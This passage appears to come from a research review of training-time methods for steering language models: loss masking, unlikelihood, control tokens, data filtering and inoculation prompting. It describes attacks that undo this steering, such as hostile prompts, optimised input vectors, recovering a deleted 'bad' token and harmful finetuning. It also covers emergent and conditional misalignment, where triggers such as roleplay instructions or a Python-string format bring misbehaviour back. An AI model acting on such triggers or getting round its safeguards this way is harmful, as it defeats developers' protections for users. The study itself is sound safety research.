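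Negative weights allow the loss to fall without limit, which is a common concern, but this was not a serious problem in these experiments. Glarou and Jaggi tried a version that stopped pushing a token down once its probability was below that of a random guess, but the version without this cutoff gave a better trade-off in small models. The ordinary training steps between the negatively weighted ones probably repair much of the incidental damage.

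The method depends on separate optimiser statistics for the two kinds of step. When a model with 113 million parameters shared them, its loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. Classifier errors also do more harm than they would with a mask, because the reversed loss trains the model against any harmless document that the classifier wrongly selects. Reversing the loss only on medical tokens did slightly less damage to biology knowledge, but made the medical knowledge easier to restore with later training.

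### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used token weights so that the model would learn to recognise toxic text but not produce it. Their selective loss is the ordinary training loss on low-risk tokens, and is either masked or replaced by the unlikelihood loss on high-risk ones.

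The researchers repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model whose training data had already been filtered for toxicity, with about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit documents mixed in. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. Masking removed the loss on sentences that were possibly or definitely toxic, which made up a little over half of the Reddit text. The unlikelihood loss applied only to the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well slightly degraded the model.

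The researchers tested recognition by training simple classifiers on each model's internal activations, and tested generation by having the models continue 2,000 passages from RealToxicityPrompts. Ordinary training on the Reddit text improved recognition but made the output much more toxic. Both forms of selective loss improved recognition even more, with far less toxic output. Training only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic text and not just from more Reddit text.

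This is better evidence for keeping abusive text in the corpus than the inconclusive detection tests in the Nvidia experiment. But a classifier trained on the activations can find information that the model doesn't use when generating text.

Neither method made the models noticeably worse at predicting general text. On harmless Reddit text, perplexity was 17.14 with masks, 17.41 with ordinary training on all the Reddit documents, and 17.91 with unlikelihood. Penalising toxic Reddit sentences seems to have made the model somewhat worse at writing like Reddit users in general. As the researchers increased the toxic data from 20 million to 320 million tokens, models trained with masks kept getting better at recognising toxic text, and their output became more toxic much more slowly than with ordinary training.

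### Masks compared with control tokens

Control tokens also let a model learn from toxic text, but the model becomes good at writing it after the "bad" token. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker could exploit this, especially one who has the model's weights and can supply any token. A model trained with masking gets much less training in writing such text. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a model with control tokens for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show how much safer masking is.

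Masking also makes a model somewhat less flexible. Tan and colleagues point out that a film script may need unsafe dialogue for its villains, and suggest that control tokens might be better than entirely removing the model's ability to write such dialogue.

Developers can also mask the loss on the control token itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches a model a new token that marks quarantined text during a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The loss is zero wherever this token is the target, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it. In a comparison of two 120-billion-parameter models, the one trained with the mask was markedly safer after fine-tuning on risky advice and retained slightly more capability. The paper doesn't have a good explanation for the difference. This mask wouldn't suit the harmfulness tags in *Safety Pretraining*,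 because SafeBeam relies on the model predicting them.

### Masking private details

Masking suits personal data because a developer rarely wants a model to reproduce a password but may want it to learn from the surrounding code. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) find private text without a list of what to look for. They run a publicly available model over the data and mask short spans to which it assigns very low probability, since a random password is harder to predict than a common line of code.

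They tested this with 100 invented private values, such as usernames and recovery credentials, spread over 10,000 code documents. An attacker saw about the first three-quarters of each value and had 128 attempts to complete it. After ordinary pretraining, the attack approximately recovered 97% of the values. Surprise masking reduced this to 18% at a moderate threshold and 2% at the strictest, while masking the same number of random tokens left it above 90%. At a similar level of privacy, surprise masking also preserved more coding ability than the alternatives.

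The test favoured the method somewhat, because the values were certain to be unfamiliar to the public model. The model might predict an email address that appears on many websites, and the method could then miss it. Leaving some copies of a value unmasked can also matter more than the overall share of private tokens masked, so the method can find repeats of a masked span and mask those too.

The method was less suitable for deleting private text from a dataset before release. On a collection of credentials in code, its F1 score was only 0.471, and more sophisticated detectors did better. Deleting a few extra lines damages the dataset, whereas masking them during training may do almost no harm. Loss masking can't replace deletion here, because others could still read the private text in the released dataset.

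### Training on the model's own continuations

Masks and weights act on existing text, so they give the model no direct feedback on its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues provide this feedback with Self-Improving Pretraining. They split each document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The model being trained writes up to 16 continuations of the opening, and a stronger model judges them. In some versions, the stronger model also judges the original continuation or a rewritten one.

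In the main experiments, direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. A simpler version trains only on the best candidate, which is like filtering, except that the candidates can include the model's own writing. Even a perfect filter on fixed text could only select from what people had already written, whereas these candidates change as the model improves, and the judge can penalise errors that never occurred in the corpus. The disadvantage is that the judge has to score new text throughout every training run.

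The researchers continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, with a separate run for each goal:

| Goal | Measure | Ordinary training | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wins against the starting model | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factuality | Average of factuality tests | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | Average of safety tests | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The average on standard benchmarks also rose, from 46.8 to 50.8 in the quality experiment and from 47.9 to 49.1 in the safety experiment, so there was no sign that the training reduced general capability. However, each training step took much more compute. Training for safety did not improve factuality, so a developer who wants both has to reward each of them.

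The quality and factuality results may be inflated, because GPT-OSS-120B judged the continuations in training and also graded the final models. The safety result is more independent, since a smaller Llama model was the judge during training. But the score on a set of unsafe requests rose only from 35.0 to 49.0, which leaves much room for improvement.

Fixed rewrites can account for much of the safety gain. Models trained from scratch scored 85.2 on safety with ordinary text, 96.7 with rewritten text and 97.5 when a judge chose between the rewrite and the model's own continuation. The judge mainly improved quality, raising the win rate against the original Llama model from 1.6% to 32.4%. In continued training without a judge, a model that learned from its own single continuations collapsed and produced meaningless words and symbols. It still scored 99.5 on safety, so a high safety score alone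 is poor evidence that a model is useful.

### Suppressing behaviour or removing knowledge

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a mask can suppress a word without removing the knowledge around it. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, masking or penalising only the authors' names, then asked questions about them:

| Training on the facts | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
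|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied names from the questions. The masked model mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead. It could still answer many of the questions, but its share of fully correct answers was about 7 percentage points lower.

In the medical experiments, masks covered the facts themselves, so the models never learned to state most of them. Whether masking removes knowledge therefore depends on how much of the relevant text it covers. Placeholders remove knowledge more thoroughly than masks because the model can't learn from reading the words they replace. They also made the medical knowledge about four times harder to restore through fine-tuning than masks did.

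Control tokens only suppress behaviour. The same is probably true of Self-Improving Pretraining, since its safety results give no evidence that the model forgot what unsafe text looks like. The loss of capability can therefore be small, although conditional training did reduce programming ability in the 2023 comparison. Filtering and reversed losses can remove knowledge, but they also worsen performance in related subjects, as happened with biology here.

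A model that knows no medicine may still invent medical advice when asked, so Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds almost equally often. In small models, however, token filtering made neurology and infectious disease much harder to tell apart, so a developer might struggle to allow questions about one while refusing questions about the other.

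## Whether the steering holds against prompts and later training

A model trained with control tokens can still write the unwanted text, so the developer relies on the "good" label to keep it from doing so. A user might override the label with a hostile prompt, and someone who has the weights can change the model.

### How context can override a label

A model without labels has to infer the kind of text from the context, so whoever writes the context controls that inference. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, in which a few Reddit-like sentences could make the model write like Reddit. If the developer supplies the kind of text as a label, the model no longer has to infer it, and in principle the user can't change it.

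A control token is part of the same input as the user's words, and the network uses it as one more piece of evidence. If labels are sometimes wrong, even a perfect model should sometimes discount them. Suppose one in 1,000 documents labelled "good" is actually hostile, and insulting sentences are 20 times as common in hostile documents as in friendly ones. If the sentences count as independent evidence, the chance that a "good" document is hostile is 2% after one insulting sentence, 29% after two, and 89% after three.

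Sentence labels should be harder to override, because a new label can come right before each sentence. But the 2023 models wrote prose after a single "good" token, so their later sentences depended heavily on the context.

Training also does little to make the network rely on the label over the context. A label helps the network predict a sentence only to the extent that the network couldn't already predict the label. In the earlier example with 5% good sentences, the label lowers the loss by at most 0.20 per sentence on average, out of about 46. If the context makes the label 99% predictable, the average reduction is below 0.06. The label lowers the loss much more when it contradicts the context. Those are the cases the developer cares about, but the training data contain few of them.

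### A separate channel for the control signal

Castillo and colleagues built two models, with about 3 billion and 400 million parameters, that keep the control signal out of the text stream. An encoder network reads a list of features that describe the next segment of about 256 tokens, and a decoder network writes the text and can look up the encoder's output. Because nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, the user's words can't change how the model represents the signal, although they can still affect how the decoder uses it.

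The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on a small open model from Google. The researchers discarded features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and merged similar ones. The larger model had 844 units, each with a short description in English. The signal can mark each unit as present or absent, or leave it out, so it carries far more information than a choice between "good" and "bad". The researchers also spliced the training text so that earlier segments were less predictive of later ones. This produces many more cases where the signal and the context disagree, which are rare in ordinary labelled text.

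When the model writes without steering, it predicts the features of its own next segment and uses this prediction as the signal. To steer it, the developer blends the prediction with a target computed from either example texts or a one-sentence description of the desired concept.

### Automated attacks on the steering

To test robustness, the researchers steered models towards 50 concepts and had a language model score from 0 to 2 how strongly each concept appeared in the replies. The attacks added material to the user's instruction to make the concept disappear while keeping the reply fluent. One attack used a language model to propose additions and kept those that worked, and a second trained a model to write them. A third optimised a few input vectors directly, which requires access to the weights and is stronger than anything a user could type.

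The main baselines were two versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, finetuned on the same steered conversations. One received the concept as an instruction in the prompt, and the other received a list of feature labels with levels, as in SteerLM.

| Steering method | Effect kept, proposed additions | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Effect kept, optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
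| Separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

The gap between 92% and 85% is too small to mean much alone, but the other two attacks show a much larger difference. Before any attack, the prompted model steered more strongly than the separate channel. After the attack with optimised vectors, the prompted model scored 0.56, against 1.06 for the separate channel.

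These baselines differ from the 3-billion-parameter model in both their pretraining data and how they receive the signal. The 400-million-parameter experiment removes the difference in data. It compares a 412-million-parameter model that has the separate channel with an ordinary 399-million-parameter decoder trained on the same data with the same recipe. After each attack on the input, the model with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary decoder scored at most 0.83.

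The comparison with the matched control is good evidence that the combination of a separate channel, early training, a rich signal and spliced text works. It is weaker evidence that the separate channel is responsible, because the matched control appears to have had no control signal during pretraining. A fairer test of control tokens would pretrain a model with the same labels inside its text stream. The experiments also measure whether a requested concept stays in the reply. A developer worried about toxicity wants to keep a concept out, which may be easier or harder.

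### Costs, and attacks on the model's internals

The larger model scored slightly below the finetuned Pythia on most benchmarks, such as MMLU (35.0% against 38.6%) and HumanEval (14.0% against 15.2%). Castillo and colleagues blame repeated data, because only 54 billion of their 500 billion training tokens are distinct. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the larger model on fresh text.

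The researchers reused the labels in each pass over the data, so extracting the features took only 5–10% of the compute budget. They estimate that labelling a dataset of the same length without repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining. A toxicity classifier for "good" and "bad" labels can be far smaller than the 4-billion-parameter model that supplied these features, so labelling with it could take less compute.

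The protection is also limited to attacks through text input. The attack removed most of the steering when it could write vectors directly into 14 of the model's layers. Adding a vector to the network's internal state weakened the separate channel about as much as it weakened steering methods added after training. Anyone who downloads the weights can make both kinds of change, but users of a hosted model can't. An attacker might also choose text that distorts the model's predictions of its own next features, although Castillo and colleagues expect that this would require access to the weights too.

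### The callable "bad" mode

Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who can supply the "bad" token can ask for unwanted text. The risk is greatest when other people have the model's weights.

How much the "bad" token helps the attacker depends on the threshold. As with "good", if a share B of the corpus carries the "bad" label, the label can make any text at most 1/B times as common. In the 2023 toxicity experiment, B was about 95%, so the token could make insults at most about 1.05 times as common. With a looser threshold that labels only 2% of sentences "bad", the factor can be as high as 50. The strict threshold therefore has a safety advantage separate from any effect on the quality of the "good" text. Korbak and colleagues did not systematically compare what their models could do in the "good" and "bad" modes.

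On a hosted service, the developer can strip the token from user input and prevent the model from writing it. For a public release, one suggestion is to delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the parameters, so that an attacker would have to rediscover its embedding. One of the researchers behind the 2023 comparison agreed, and added that the developer could block the token's direction in activation space by removing any component of the network's internal state that points the same way as the embedding.

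Deleting the token's embedding removes very little. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, an embedding is 768 numbers out of 124 million, and the other weights still hold everything the network learned to do after reading the token. Someone with the weights could train a replacement vector on examples of unwanted text without changing the rest of the model. The optimised vectors in Castillo and colleagues' experiments work on a similar principle, and four of them were enough to undo most of the steering in the prompted baselines. A hostile context may also produce unwanted text without a special token, because a model that has learned to predict its labels has learned that such text is usually "bad".

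Blocking the direction should do more, but only if the network also uses that direction to represent "bad" when it infers "bad" from context. Later layers can represent it differently. Anyone with the weights can also remove the block or finetune around it. Korbak and colleagues didn't report a test of either measure.

An attacker can still get insults from a conditionally trained model after the "bad" token is deleted, but how much this matters depends on the alternative. A model trained with plain MLE can write insults without a token, so the attacker has roughly the same ability with either model and slightly more work with the conditional one. Conditional training looks much worse when compared with a model that never learned the material.

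### Filtering under harmful finetuning

The best evidence on models that never learned the material comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Its strong filter removed every document with at least two terms related to biological threats, which was 8–9% of the corpus. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the models trained on the filtered data showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

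The experimenters then tried to teach the models the missing material by finetuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this finetuning more than ten times as long as the safeguards they were compared with. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the amount the models had already trained on. Filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but an attacker with enough text and compute could presumably still restore it.

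Finetuning can also undo a safeguard by accident. The strongest alternative in the comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics unchanged. Like circuit breaking, conditional training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it may be similarly fragile. However, the tagged models in *Safety Pretraining* withstood some finetuning with the help of SafeBeam.

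Filtering can also fail when the prompt supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. However, no defence or combination of defences held up when the models were finetuned and then given the abstract with each question.

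This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the relevant passage gains less from the model. It could even be useful on a hosted service, where a developer could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and give trusted users a database that supplies it.

As *Deep Ignorance* itself suggests, this protection probably doesn't extend to toxicity, so finetuning may remove much of filtering's advantage over labels in that case.

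### Labelling unwanted behaviour during finetuning

A developer who can't remove unwanted behaviour from the finetuning data can label it instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They then use the model without the instruction, hoping that it won't show the behaviour. Conditional training differs in that the developer supplies a "good" label when using the model.

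In their simplest experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. In a second version, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the instruction. The finetuned model answered in French.

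The same method works against emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

The training loss likely explains this. It pushes up the score of the correct token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

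If this is right, the instruction has to mean something to the model beforehand, and the experiments found that it does. A string with no relevant meaning didn't prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did an instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the bad behaviour. After the researchers taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation. A similar attempt with Alice, who used capitals, worked less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions which elicit the unwanted trait more strongly tend to be better inoculations.

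### When the unwanted behaviour returns

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had noticed that some prompts brought the broad misalignment back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the original instruction was not the only trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. When tested without the instruction, most models trained with it almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Similar instructions also raised it, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

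Results varied a great deal between training runs. A different inoculation, an instruction about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, worked better, and the persona returned only after very similar prompts. The size of the problem therefore depends on the wording, in ways nobody can yet predict well. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that brought the behaviour back more strongly also put the model into an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation context. A developer could use this as a partial guide to which prompts to test.

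Some training conditions reduce the effect. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. Given the same instruction at test time, the model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 22% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned replies. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers gave no such benefit. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 6.3% to 3.1%.

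A newly invented token might mark a context more precisely than an ordinary word, which is close in meaning to many others. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested this with its quarantine token. The 120-billion-parameter model first learned the token from about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in the context it marks and behave normally elsewhere. The model was then finetuned on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. When later prompted without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model finetuned with the same prompts but not first trained on the documents.

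The boundary leaked when the system prompt contained a related English word, even though none of these prompts contained the token:

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the finetuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0–2%, so the words alone weren't causing the behaviour. But part of the leak may come from the sentence frame rather than the words' meaning, because the finetuning prompts also told the model that it was in some mode or environment. Testing a phrase such as "in baking mode" would show how much the frame contributes. The method did little for a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results at 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompts were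 at least as good overall.

### How far this applies to control tokens

Conditional training should separate good and unwanted behaviour more sharply than inoculation does. In most of the inoculation experiments, every example of the unwanted behaviour carries the instruction, but there may be few or no comparable examples of good behaviour without it, so the model has to generalise to prompts where the instruction is missing. Conditional training shows the model billions of tokens under both labels, often in the same document, which trains it directly to write clean text after "good". The experiment with Spanish and French is closer to conditional training, and it worked well, although the researchers didn't try to elicit Spanish.

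On the other hand, the model can learn labels that the developer never intended. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary assistant conversations, without inoculation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The format had become a label for the bad data. In a web corpus, the "bad" token appears with particular forums, topics and styles, and any of these could compete with a "good" token in the prompt. The lists of email addresses that got past the label in the 2023 red-teaming may be an example.

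A developer can respond by repeating "good" right before each sentence of the reply. Adding training examples in which a "good" sentence follows hostile text would also help, and splicing does roughly this for the separate channel. Safety tests should include prompts that resemble the text labelled "bad", because tests with only neutral prompts could easily miss the problem.

Just before release, a developer could also train the model to write clean text even after the "bad" token. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a similar remedy for inoculated models, which restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without it. With control tokens, this training would keep users from getting the unwanted text simply by supplying the "bad" token. The knowledge would remain in the weights, though, and *Deep Ignorance* gives good reason to doubt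 that such a late correction would survive much finetuning.

A fairly simple experiment would be to take models pretrained with MLE, filtering and control tokens, finetune each on increasing amounts of toxic text, and measure how quickly the toxicity returns with and without the "good" token. The 2023 comparison didn't include this test.
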